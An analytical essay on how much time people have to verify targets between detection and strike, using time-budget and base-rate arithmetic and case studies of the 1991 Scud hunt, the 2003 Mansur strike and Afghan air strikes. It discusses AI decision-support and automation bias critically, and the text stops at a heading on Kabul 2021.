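# Time to Check: Human Verification Between Detection and Strike in Military Targeting

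## How a detection becomes a strike, and where people check it

Human verification in military targeting is the checking that people do between the first report of a possible target and the release of a weapon against it. Sensors and software now produce such reports in large numbers, and armed forces want to act on them faster. *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) lists the time it takes to turn information into action among the alliance's most pressing vulnerabilities. Many legal and humanitarian experts worry instead that having less time for a decision weakens the review behind it. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) summarise this argument in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI.

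Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, declared under oath that US forces had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Task & Purpose confirmed that his statement was authentic. His figures average out at about one target every three minutes. We can infer very little from this average about how long anyone looked at any one target, because many teams work at once and staff may have prepared a target long before the war, so it helps to follow a single target from start to finish.

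A cue is a report from a sensor, an algorithm or an analyst that something at a given place may be a target. Decision latency is the time from the cue to the release of the weapon. Checking time is the part of decision latency in which people can test whether the cue is right. A long decision latency can include very little checking time if most of it is spent passing messages and finding an aircraft for the strike.

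### One truck through the kill chain

Militaries call the steps of a strike the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts that "engage" and "assess" were added later.

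Two public manuals set out the steps in detail: the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021). The Air Force released a revision of its manual on 1 May 2026. According to the Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the revision adds requirements on reducing civilian harm, updates 50 definitions and incorporates recent changes to dynamic targeting, the fast kind of targeting described below.

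Suppose a large truck pulls off a road and parks beside a farm building. It may be a fuel tanker, or it may be a mobile missile launcher, called a transporter-erector-launcher (TEL) because it carries, raises and fires its missile.

A drone passes over, and software running on its video marks the truck as a possible launcher. This detection is called the cue, and it is part of the "find" step. It goes to the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs an air campaign, where the staff in charge of the current day's missions decide how to respond. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give them four options: pursue the truck at once, hand it to the planners for a later day, keep looking until they know what it is, or drop it, in which case they may also enter it on the no-strike list. So far nobody has checked much. The software has only matched a shape, and the cue is a false alarm if the truck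 is a tanker.

To "fix" the truck, the staff turn more sensors on it to establish what it is and exactly where it is. They need positive identification, which is the required degree of certainty that an object is a lawful military target. The evidence can be visual, electronic emissions, or a reply (or lack of one) from a friend-or-foe system. The U.S. Air Force divides the broader task of identification into levels, starting with whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle it is, and then, where possible, what its operators intend to do. An analyst might be quite sure that the truck belongs to the enemy army without knowing whether it carries a missile or diesel.

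A lack of available sensors can delay this step as easily as a lack of time. Tollast and colleagues point out that locating a radio or radar by its signal becomes less accurate with distance, and that an enemy can send out false signals. Unless the target is in remote, unpopulated country, the staff will therefore want to check the detection with an imaging or radar sensor, which other units will also be requesting.

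While one sensor "tracks" the truck, the staff check only that it is still the same truck. If it drives into a wood and comes out among other trucks, they have to fix it again. Tracking also means that if the truck leaves the farm, the staff still have the chance to strike it or keep checking it, as long as a drone can follow it.

Most of the formal checks happen in the step called "target". Staff check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when forces may shoot) and the lists of off-limits or restricted places. Specialists measure the coordinates, match a weapon to the truck and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of the harm that weapon would do to nearby civilians and civilian property at the chosen aim point. For a truck beside a farm building, the estimate depends heavily on whether anyone is in the building,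 which can't be determined from a table of blast distances.

A military lawyer advises, and an officer with the authority to engage approves or refuses. The air component commander may hold that authority or delegate it to the officer running the day's operations. For some sensitive targets, the authority lies above the joint force commander, which adds another call and another wait. The U.S. Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (8 June 2026) requires targeting staff in flying units who adjust the weapon solution they were given to send the change to the engagement authority for validation before the mission. According to Air Force doctrine, this step can take longer than any other.

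In the "Engage" step, the staff must confirm once more that the truck is hostile before the order goes out. The crew must then receive and understand the order. Identification continues during the engagement, so a change on the ground, such as a family car pulling up beside the truck, can still alter the decision before the weapon is launched.

After the strike, in the "assess" step, sensors observe the result. The first assessment checks whether the weapon hit and estimates the damage, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second strike. Although this step is meant to provide feedback, a mistake about the target's identity can go unnoticed, at least until someone examines the site more closely, because a burnt-out tanker could pass the check as well as a burnt-out launcher.

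The six steps do not need six groups of people. If the crew of an armed drone or a fighter with a targeting camera finds the truck, that crew may be able to carry out nearly the whole sequence, with what the Joint Chiefs call a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". This saves minutes, but it also removes colleagues who might have looked at the same picture and identified the truck as a tanker.

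### Planned targets and sudden ones

The truck is an example of dynamic targeting, which means striking targets found or confirmed too late for the planned cycle. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff have studied and approved in advance. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether there is time to put the target into a plan or an air tasking order, which normally schedules a single day's missions. Work on each day's order usually starts 72 to 96 hours ahead, while the whole process for a dynamic target may have to be finished in minutes.

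According to the U.S. Air Force, deliberate targeting isn't only for buildings, and dynamic targeting isn't only for vehicles. Planners can keep an aircraft on call for a truck they expect to appear, and a building can become an urgent, dynamic target when a particular person walks into it. Under Air Force doctrine, the steps of the two processes, including the checks, differ in timing but not in substance. The doctrine also acknowledges that dynamic targeting leaves less time to coordinate and to consider fuses and directions of attack, and that crews sometimes use a weapon that is already airborne instead of the best one. This raises the risk of failure, harm to friendly troops and collateral damage, which commanders are supposed to weigh against the risk of letting the target go.

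Commanders therefore have some choice in how much checking a sudden target gets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of enemy weapons of mass destruction, where a commander in a major war may accept more danger to civilians for a quicker response, while a limited operation may call for slower and more detailed coordination. They also recommend making as many decisions as possible beforehand. Commanders can set priorities, acceptable risk and the limits of each officer's authority before a truck appears, but they cannot determine in advance whether that truck is a launcher.

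Planned targets allow more time for checking, but the information behind them may be old. Age of information means how long ago someone last confirmed the facts behind a strike decision, and it is separate from checking time. The staff looking at the truck may have ten minutes to check it, using video that is five seconds old. The staff preparing a strike on a barracks may have three weeks, using a file whose last photograph is two years old. If the army has since moved out and someone else has moved in, three more weeks with the same file will only make the staff more confident in it. They need a new photograph. Doctrine leaves room for one, since staff are meant to validate planned targets again before execution, but this validation can catch the change only if it uses information collected after the army left.

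Even with fresh information, more time helps only if there is a check that would expose the error. A good dummy launcher looks much the same through one camera after twenty minutes as after two, but a sensor that detects heat or metal might reveal it in seconds. So when a strike goes wrong, haste is only one possible cause. The information may have been out of date, or the check needed to expose the error may not have been available.

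### What the software does and what the person can do

In most current arrangements, software takes part in several of these steps but a person makes the decision. Software that finds, ranks or recommends in this way is called a decision-support system. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists targeting tasks that such tools assist with or perform: merging intelligence, spotting and tracking objects, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage, and assessing the strike afterwards. Human-machine teaming is a broader term for dividing a task between people and software. It is loose enough to cover both an analyst who draws every box on the screen with a little help from software and one who clicks through boxes that a program has drawn.

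If a reviewer does not respond in time, a strike that requires their approval does not happen and the target is lost, but a strike they can only veto goes ahead unchecked. This difference can shrink in practice, because an officer who approves every recommendation within a few seconds has much the same effect as one who holds a veto and never uses it.

Official language does not always make clear which arrangement is meant. Tollast and colleagues quote the principle "automation by default, human by exception" from March 2026 slides on Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. That principle is unremarkable for sorting incoming data, but for approving strikes it would give people only a veto. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", and staff gave the RUSI researchers differing accounts of how their own roles would change.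 Tollast and colleagues also sketch a possible chain with no person in it, in which a drone inspects something that a satellite has detected and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit.

David Deptula, the retired US general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. This distinction is useful, but it overlooks the cases in between, where a person has full authority to decide but only ninety seconds to do so.

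People can misuse a machine's advice in opposite ways. Automation bias is following the advice when it is wrong, or missing what the machine failed to flag. For example, an analyst might approve a strike on the tanker because the software labeled it a launcher. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the advice when it is right, as when an analyst ignores a real launcher because the software has been mislabeling tankers as launchers all morning. More time doesn't help with either problem if the analyst spends it looking at the label.

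### The time budget

How many minutes there are can be put as a subtraction:

$$C = W - (D + R + S + F)$$

Here *C* is the checking time and *W* is how long the target stays in reach. *D* is the time until something detects it, *R* the time to relay the cue to the people who decide, *S* the time to select and prepare a weapon, and *F* the weapon's flight time.

In an example with invented numbers, the truck stays at the farm for 40 minutes, and the drone's software detects it after ten. Relaying the cue takes five minutes, choosing a weapon takes ten, and the weapon takes five to arrive. That leaves 40 − 30 = 10 minutes for checking. The decision latency is longer, at 25 minutes, because it runs from the cue at minute 10 to minute 35, the last moment when the weapon can be released and still arrive in time.

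If the staff get better software, detection drops to five minutes, relay to one and the choice of weapon to four, while the flight still takes five. How the 15 minutes saved are used depends on the people who gain that time.

| Minutes | Before the software | Savings go to checking | Savings go to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Relay | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of weapon | 10 | 4 | 4 |
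| Checking | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Flight | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Impact after | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Decision latency | 25 | 30 | 10 |

With the same software, checking time can rise to two and a half times what it was or fall by half. A commander may have good reason to take the faster option, because if the truck really is a launcher, it may fire at minute 25. The staff also don't know at the time that *W* is 40. They have an estimate that they revise as they watch, and if they fear that the truck will leave at any moment, they will act as though *W* were much smaller.

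The sum is based on doing the steps one after another, but both manuals let staff work on several at once. If an analyst keeps studying the video while a colleague picks the weapon, the time for checking can increase from the original ten minutes to as many as twenty, without new software.

A command can also use the saved time to process more targets, and then the limit on checking time is the number of reviewers rather than the truck's timetable. Suppose one team reviews every cue. Before the new software, three cues arrive each hour, so the team could spend 20 minutes on each, but the truck's timetable allows only ten. If the new software produces 20 cues an hour, the same team has three minutes for each, even though the timetable now allows 25. Using the full 25 minutes on every cue would take nine teams. In this example, even if no one orders reviewers to hurry, a command that buys faster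 detection without adding teams cuts its checking time from ten minutes to three.

This is why staffing plans deserve as much attention as software. NATO Allied Command Transformation expects its Next Generation Targeting project to shorten the delay between information and decision, shrink staffs and let them "track and validate more targets". Fewer people and more targets both reduce the human time available for each target. The plan can still work if software takes over enough of the checking. It plausibly can for some checks, such as comparing coordinates with a no-strike list, but it is much less suited to finding out whether there is a family in the farm building.

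The Digital Targeting Web slides go further and say that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that this misunderstands safeguards, which by their nature slow a process down because they are extra steps. They are surely right about any single check. The time budget allows a weaker version of the British ambition, in which the whole cycle gets faster while the check inside it gets longer, but only if someone reserves the minutes for checking. In the example, release at minute 25 would leave 15 minutes for checking and still be ten minutes faster than before. Several of the practitioners whom the RUSI researchers interviewed doubted that such rigorous safeguards were needed, arguing that the enemy does not feel bound by them. There is also little detailed public data on whether the checks in recent digital targeting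 have been sufficient, so it is necessary to look at particular campaigns.

Software mainly affects *D*, *R* and *S*. It can lengthen *W* a little by helping a sensor keep tracking a moving truck, but otherwise *W* depends on the driver. A missile launcher's crew has good reason to keep it short.

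## The hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991

In January and February 1991, Iraqi crews fired 88 Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from truck-mounted launchers. The US-led coalition controlled the air but could rarely find the trucks. Iraq had modified the Scud, a Soviet ballistic missile, to fly farther, which made it less accurate and less reliable. Rosenau (2001), in *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a study for the US think tank RAND, explains that the missile had little military value but great political value, because Iraq hoped to draw Israel into the war and so drive the Arab states out of the coalition. American commanders came under heavy pressure to stop the launches. By the end of the war, coalition aircraft had flown 2,493 sorties against Scud targets of all kinds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992).

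### No cue before the launch

The coalition knew where Iraq's fixed launch sites were and bombed them in the opening hours, but Iraq never fired from them. Most of the missile force had already left its main bases by late August 1990, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM*, a partly declassified postwar assessment. Analysts knew roughly how far the modified missile flew, so they narrowed the search by drawing arcs 580 to 620 kilometres from the likely targets and looking for launchers there. But western Iraq alone, where crews fired at Israel, covers about 29,000 square miles.

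Iraqi crews made their launchers hard to find. Rosenau reports that Soviet crews typically took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire the missile, while the Iraqis, drawing on their earlier war with Iran, had cut this to under half an hour. They hid the launchers in gullies and under highway bridges and avoided transmissions that might have given them away. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Voices From the War*, they often waited out clear nights and fired under cloud, which hid the launch point from aircraft above.

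The coalition could make almost no use of the half hour a crew spent setting up, because it usually detected the launcher only when the missile was fired. By then the crew was about to leave. In Frontline's *Atkinson on the scuds*, the journalist Rick Atkinson describes trucks that could set up, fire and drive off within minutes.

### From the satellite to the aircraft

US early-warning satellites detected the heat of a Scud's motor while it burned. According to the Department of Defense, US Space Command assessed the detection and "rapidly passed alert data" to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, and to allies. The department's account gives no figure in minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions six minutes' warning, but the missile's whole flight lasted only about six minutes, and the warning was for people near the point of impact, such as those in Tel Aviv, who needed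 to know that a missile was coming. A pilot hunting the launcher needed to know where in the desert the missile had come from, and then had to fly there.

Aircraft waited fairly close by. On the night of 23 January, for example, four F-15E fighter-bombers circled 15 to 20 minutes' flight from the western launch areas, with eight more on alert to replace them.

A second chain began with British and American special forces, who searched the western desert at night. When a British team found a target, it radioed the air operations centre in Riyadh, which passed the report through an airborne control aircraft to the pilots. At first the teams had no agreed procedure and had to call on an emergency frequency. Rosenau reports that even after liaison officers had joined the centre, 50 minutes or more passed between a team identifying a target and the bombs arriving. Some British soldiers, tired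 of waiting, fired their own anti-tank missiles instead.

Those 50 minutes harmed the check less than one might expect, because as long as the target stayed in place, a nearby team could keep watching it from much closer than any pilot could. If the target drove off, the pilots had to search again.

### How the search area grows

How far a launcher could get is the one part of this for which there is an official figure. Pentagon officials, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992) reports, said that it could be five miles from its launch site in ten minutes. That is an average of half a mile a minute, and if the ten minutes start at the launch, the average already includes the time to pack up. Searchers who don't know which way the truck went have to cover a circle:

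$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

Here *A* is the area, *v* is the launcher's average speed and *t* is the time since the launch. At half a mile a minute, the circle covers about 79 square miles after 10 minutes (the Pentagon's figure was 78), 314 after 20 and 707 after 30, so tripling the time makes the area nine times as large.

The circle also keeps growing while the aircraft searches it. Ten minutes after the launch, it grows by about 16 square miles a minute, and after 30 minutes, by about 47. A crew that searches more slowly than the circle grows falls further behind the longer it looks.

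This is a worst case, because large trucks mostly keep to roads. A British sergeant whom Rosenau quotes said that one could generally work out a launcher's destination from the road layout. If a single road runs past the launch point in both directions, searchers have 10 miles of it to check after 10 minutes and 30 miles after 30 minutes, which is far more manageable. A launcher may also reach a prepared hiding place, such as under a bridge, within minutes. The search area then stops growing, but the launcher is harder to see. Searching roads is also difficult because they are full of other trucks. The Defense Intelligence Agency noted that the Iraqis liked launch areas with plenty of other vehicles, and thought this was one reason pilots attacked so many false targets.

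### What the crews saw and what they hit

Some patrols needed no relay because their aircrews saw the launch themselves. This happened 42 times, and on eight of those occasions the crews located a target well enough to release a weapon. The 42 were sightings of launches, although Rosenau describes them as sightings of launchers. A launch is much easier to see, and the British sergeant said the fireball was visible for 30 miles across flat desert. The crews started with a flash on the ground and in most cases never found the truck, whereas Rosenau's wording implies that they kept losing trucks they had already found.

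An aircraft flying ten miles a minute would cross those 30 miles in three minutes. By then the search circle, its radius growing by half a mile a minute, would cover about seven square miles. That was still too large, because F-15E crews generally could not pick out a launcher even when they knew which square mile the Scud had come from, and the circle outgrows one square mile in 68 seconds. On 9 February, two F-15Es on patrol saw a launch towards Israel but could not find the launcher. Two more joined them within five minutes and also failed to find it.

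The US Air Force had some warning of this. In late 1990 it flew several types of strike aircraft at night against a real Scud launcher. The crews had its exact coordinates but found it almost impossible to make out, especially with the missile lowered. In an infrared or radar image it looked like any other large truck. Flying lower would have given a better view, but patrols usually stayed above 15,000 feet, and the Israelis complained during the war that these tactics were not aggressive enough. F-15E crews did often go below the clouds to look, which put them within range of anti-aircraft guns.

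Pilots and special forces nevertheless reported hitting about 100 mobile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the Pentagon's post-war study of the air campaign, concluded that most of these, and possibly all, were decoys, other vehicles or objects with a similar signature. The Department of Defense repeats this finding in its own later account. The total should have aroused suspicion at the time, because it was nearly three times the 36 mobile launchers that planners believed Iraq had, though that estimate later proved too low.

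UN inspectors later accounted for as many as 19 surviving launchers, although that count may include some that were only parts. They found no hard evidence that air attack had destroyed any. A few may still have been destroyed, as the Survey allowed, but these findings give very little support to the claim of a hundred.

The pilots instead hit targets such as tanker trucks on the road to Jordan, which gave off heat in much the same pattern as a launcher. They may also have hit Bedouin families, whose long, heated tents could look like canvas-covered Scuds at night.

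Checks after a strike were no more reliable than checks before it. On 30 January, Central Command showed reporters a video from an F-15E and identified at least three vehicles in it as mobile launchers, but they were far more likely commercial fuel trucks.

Decoys are a harder problem than tankers. A tanker resembles a launcher by accident, so a closer look or another angle may well show the difference. Decoy builders copy the features they expect the other side to look for, so a second or third analyst looking at the same image will probably be fooled too. Iraq had bought dummy launchers from East Germany and then built its own copies. UN observers on the ground could not tell the best of these decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards.

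A check against decoys has to rely on something they can't easily imitate. In 1991 the most obvious such thing was the launch itself. A vehicle kept in view from the moment it fired could not have been a dummy or a tanker. The patrols that saw the fireball nearly had this proof, but they lost it in the few minutes before they arrived.

### Why false alarms outnumber launchers

Even with a decent detector and no Iraqi decoys, most cues would probably have been wrong because launchers were so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an area holds 2,000 large vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, and that a detector flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the other vehicles. It would flag 18 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so only 18 of its 117 cues, or about 15%, would be right.

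Now a person checks each cue before a strike and passes 90% of the true ones. An unhurried reviewer also passes 20% of the false ones, and a hurried reviewer passes 50% of them. The fractions in the table are averages.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large vehicles | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| Struck after an unhurried check | 16.2 | 19.8 | 45% |
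| Struck after a hurried check | 16.2 | 49.5 | 25% |

The unhurried check triples the share of cues that are right, and it is still wrong more often than not. Haste costs about 30 more strikes on trucks that are not launchers, without hitting a single extra launcher. The whole calculation fits in one line, where *h* is the share of false cues that the reviewer passes:

$$\frac{\text{launchers struck}}{\text{others struck}} = \frac{20}{1{,}980} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{0.90}{h}$$

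For nine strikes in ten to hit launchers, the left side has to equal 9, so *h* must be just under 2%. The reviewer would have to reject about 98 of every 100 false cues while still passing nearly all the true ones, which would be hard even without a deadline. Improving the detector helps about as much. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of other vehicles instead of 5%, 89% of strikes would hit launchers with the unhurried reviewer still passing 20% of false cues.

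All this assumes that human and machine errors are independent, so that the reviewer is no more likely to mistake a vehicle for a launcher if the detector wrongly flagged it. There is good reason to doubt this, because the detector's false cues are the vehicles that look most like launchers, and they may well look like launchers to a person too.

Suppose that 60 of the 99 false cues resemble launchers so closely that the reviewer passes 90% of them, the same rate as for real launchers, and that the reviewer passes 20% of the other 39. About 62 false cues then lead to strikes, and only 21% of strikes hit launchers. This is worse than the hurried check in the table, even though the reviewer did not hurry. If all 99 were close matches, 15% of strikes would hit launchers, the same as with no check.

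The detector and the reviewer can also make different errors. A detector may flag a sun-warmed rock that a person dismisses at a glance, and then the check does better than the table suggests. To measure whether their errors differ, a force must test its reviewers on the vehicles that its detector gets wrong, because a good score on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that they will catch the detector's errors.

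Aircrews in 1991 had no software to flag launchers. They found a hot, truck-shaped object on an infrared display and then usually decided what it was from the same display, so the check was barely independent of the detection. A look from a lower altitude or by a team on the ground might have saved some of the tanker drivers, but more time with the same picture would not have.

### Whether the hunt suppressed the launches

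The hunt may have kept Scud crews from firing even if it destroyed few launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Pete Williams, the Pentagon's spokesman, argued in 1992 that this was the real measure of success. The launch rate did fall, and an account on GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's online archive of Gulf War records, credits the intensity of the hunt with cutting launches from five a day in the first ten days to about one a day in the remaining 33. This is plausible, because a crew that hears aircraft overhead may stay hidden under a bridge for another night, whether or not the pilots can tell a launcher from a tanker.

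The Defense Intelligence Agency compared Iraq's pace of missile launches in 1991 with its pace in 1988, when it fired at Iranian cities against far less opposition. The pace was slower in 1991, but the agency did not consider this conclusive evidence of the hunt's effect, because Iraq was fighting the two wars for different ends. The agency gave more weight to launches from western Iraq, where the hunt was most intense. After the second week, Iraq managed only four launches a week from there, and the west's share of all launches kept falling.

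Rosenau is more sceptical. Launches fell from 4.7 a day in the first week to an average of 1.5 a day afterwards, but they were lowest in the third and fourth weeks and then rose while the hunt continued. This suggests that the crews had learned to work around it. Rosenau also points out that after the first week Iraq fired at Israel about as often as at the Arab states, although special forces were hunting only in the west.

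That second argument weakens the case that the ground teams suppressed launches, but hardly affects the case for the aircraft, which patrolled both areas. It is also hard to reconcile with the falling western share that the intelligence agency reported, though an average over five weeks can hide a decline. Comparing early and late launch rates has a weakness whichever side does it, because the crews may have fired fast at first with missiles already in place and slowed down when they had to fetch more. On balance, the hunt seems likely to have suppressed some launches, but nobody can say how many.

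The political case for the hunt is stronger. The coalition sent its most capable strike aircraft and some of its best soldiers after the launchers, and Rosenau concludes that this appears to have convinced Israel that it did not need to attack Iraq itself. The coalition held together. Missed launchers were also a real danger. On 25 February a single Scud hit a US barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 people. Commanders had good reason to keep aircraft over the desert, but it is much less clear that they gained anything by bombing unidentified vehicles, unless the bombing helped to keep the launcher crews in hiding.

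### Faster strikes after 1991

The Air Force and the intelligence agencies began looking for remedies almost immediately after the war. The Air Force wrote in a post-war paper that Scud-hunting had "hinged on the accuracy" of intelligence, and Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the service's early work with the Defense Intelligence Agency to get that intelligence to attacking aircraft in real time. The agency wanted shorter timelines for target intelligence, mission planning and strikes, and search areas small enough for an aircraft to cover. *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* (Stanley 2006), a thesis by a US Air Force major, recounts how the United States then spent billions of dollars on precision weapons and surveillance, and how "time-sensitive targeting" became fashionable.

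The chain had to shrink to minutes because the search circle grows with the delay. Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 10 removes eight-ninths of the area. Suppose there is one other large vehicle for every two square miles, and the detector is the same as before. After 30 minutes, the circle holds about 353 other vehicles, the detector flags 18 of them, and a cue has about a 5% chance of being the launcher. After 10 minutes, there are 39 other vehicles and two false cues, and the chance is about 31%.

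So a faster relay makes the human check easier, because the reviewer has fewer false cues to reject. Shortening the check by the same number of minutes makes it harder, as the bottom row of the table shows.

Stanley's first recommendation calls for constant surveillance of an area and the ability to tell potential targets apart before striking. Constant surveillance could keep a truck in view from the moment it fired, so nobody would have to search for it afterward. The F-15E crews of 1991 could not tell potential targets apart, even on nights when they were close enough to see the missile launch.

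## Strikes cued by human analysts: Baghdad 2003, Afghanistan 2006–2007 and Kabul 2021

In 1991, the coalition needed at least 50 minutes to bomb a location after soldiers in the Iraqi desert reported it. In 2003, the United States bombed a house in Baghdad 45 minutes after a tip that a man might have just entered it. People, not algorithms, produced that tip and the cues for the later strikes in Afghanistan, using intercepted calls, informants, drone video and what soldiers could see while under fire.

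### Forty-five minutes in Mansur

On 7 April 2003, US intelligence indicated that Saddam Hussein, perhaps with one or both of his sons, was at a meeting in Mansur, a district of Baghdad. Human Rights Watch describes the strike that followed in *Conduct of the Air War*, a chapter of its report *Off Target* (2003). The tip reportedly came from an intercepted Thuraya satellite phone call, backed by a human source. At about 2 p.m. a B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs, which left a crater where three homes had stood and killed an estimated 18 civilians. Saddam Hussein was not among the dead, and the US government later judged that radio messages in his name were probably authentic.

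Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff told reporters that the 45 minutes ran from the report that Saddam might have entered the building to the impact of the bombs. The bomber's flight took about 12 minutes. In the other 33 or so, staff had to interpret the intercept, prepare the mission and get a decision from Central Command. Preparation and approval must have taken up a good part of that time, though staff could have kept checking during the flight and called the bomber off.

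A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the staff had not had time to make an adequate collateral damage estimate. For targets planned before the war, they had made these estimates months ahead. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally approve any target with an estimate above 30 civilian casualties. If a hurried estimate is too low, a strike that should require this approval can go ahead without it.

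More time would probably have done less to establish whether Saddam was there. According to its manufacturer, the phone's position was accurate only to within 100 metres. The bombs were far more precise, with half of them expected to land within 13 metres of the aim point. The two circles differ in area by a factor of

$$\frac{\pi \times 100^2}{\pi \times 13^2} \approx 59$$

The phone could have been anywhere in about 31,400 square metres of a dense neighbourhood. It also needed an unobstructed view of the sky to get a signal, so its position alone could not show that the caller was inside any building. Human Rights Watch adds that it is unclear how Central Command linked a particular phone to a particular person.

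Another hour of checking the same coordinates would not have made them more precise. The human source was supposed to make up for this imprecision, but was wrong. The Iraqis may also have planted false signals. Four days earlier, Central Command had told its own troops to stop using Thuraya phones because the service might be compromised, and Human Rights Watch thinks it highly likely that Iraqi leaders had likewise concluded that the Americans might be listening.

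### Fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders

The Mansur strike was one of 50 quickly planned air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the war, none of which killed the intended target. Human Rights Watch studied four of them, in which 42 civilians died. Eighteen died in Mansur, 17 in Basra in a strike aimed at General Ali Hassan al-Majid, and six in the Karrada district of Baghdad in a strike aimed at Saddam's half-brother Watban. The other strike, which opened the war, killed one civilian at a farm in Dura and was aimed at a bunker that turned out not to exist.

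Because all fifty strikes failed, each probably had less than a 6% chance of killing its target. If the chance had been 6%, and each strike independent of the others, all fifty would have failed only about one time in 22 (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). A commander who had noticed after 20 or 30 strikes that every one had failed would have had good grounds to stop.

A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing strikes was "broken" because it could not keep up with operations. After the Mansur strike, McChrystal could report only "a hole in the ground" in the right place. The pace of the campaign therefore reduced the time for checking before each strike and left commanders with little knowledge of how the last strike had turned out when they approved the next.

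Human Rights Watch blames both haste and bad intelligence. The intelligence may deserve more of the blame, because US aircraft also attacked Iraqi forces in the field at short notice, and its researchers found no civilian casualties directly related to those attacks except where cluster bombs were involved. This is partly because fewer civilians live near a tank column than in central Baghdad. But a pilot can also see a tank, while nobody in the chain of command could see who was in the house in Mansur.

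Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, speaking to RFE/RL (2003), recommended either getting better intelligence for such strikes or not conducting them. Her organisation also suggested armed Predator drones as a possible alternative, because their crews can confirm a target by eye.

### Planned and rapid strikes in Afghanistan

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) draws on a database of reported air strikes in Afghanistan to compare planned attacks with rapid-response ones, which mostly supported ground troops who had run into insurgents.

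| | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombings that killed civilians | 13 | 22 |
| Civilians killed | 116 | 321 |
| Bombings that may have been planned | 1 | 1 |
| Civilians killed in those | 4 | 7 |

The two entries for planned strikes are doubtful. It is unclear whether the 2006 attack was planned, and military sources suggested that the 2007 attack, on a religious school in Paktika province, was a rocket attack rather than an air strike. If both are counted, planned strikes account for 11 of 437 deaths, or about 2.5%. AINonline's *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008) says that NATO and US Central Command disputed the organisation's casualty figures.

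Planned strikes included checks that took time. Before an attack, observers or aircraft watched the area for hours or days to learn who came and went, which the military calls a pattern-of-life analysis. Staff formally estimated the risk to civilians, and the pilot had to identify the target by sight and could call off the attack. In a rapid strike, one of the few checks was a quick damage estimate by the controller directing aircraft from the ground, who was often under fire.

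The 2.5% does not measure how much those extra hours helped, because the table covers only bombings that killed civilians and gives no total for planned or rapid strikes. If planned strikes made up 2.5% of all strikes, they were just as deadly on average as rapid ones. Human Rights Watch credits US and NATO forces with a "very good record" in planned strikes, which suggests that the planned share was much larger than 2.5%, but it does not give a count.

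A bigger difficulty is that strikes made during firefights differ from planned ones in ways that would raise the number of civilian deaths even if the controller had unlimited time to decide. A patrol whose retreat is blocked may need bombs wherever the enemy is, while planners can pick an empty road at night. Taliban fighters sometimes fired from homes and stopped the families from leaving. Many rapid strikes supported small, lightly armed special forces teams, and US rules for self-defence allowed air strikes in more situations than NATO's did.

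Some of the strikes classed as rapid were not especially fast. On 4 March 2007, after a rocket attack on an outpost in Kapisa province, American pilots saw two armed men enter a compound. Troops shelled it with mortars for an hour before an aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on the main house, killing nine civilians. A relative of the family said that US soldiers had searched the house the day before and seen women and children there. If so, American forces already knew that civilians had been in the house, but failed to pass this on to whoever ordered the bombing.

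In July 2008 an aircraft attacked a supposed group of insurgents in Nangahar province as a "target of opportunity" and killed 47 members of a wedding party. The account of the strike includes no mention of troops under attack, which suggests that hasty identification can be dangerous even outside a firefight.

A change of tactics in July 2007 came closest to a test of delay. NATO and US forces said they would hold off attacks when civilians might be harmed, and planners described orders not to call for immediate air strikes when troops met insurgents. Only 49 of the year's 321 civilian deaths came in the second half, although the tonnage of bombs rose. But the bombing had also moved to thinly populated mountains, which Human Rights Watch considers a prime reason for the drop. In the first seven months of 2008, 119 civilians died. Planned strikes look much safer, but the figures cannot show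 how much of that came from having more time to check.

### Eight hours over Kabul

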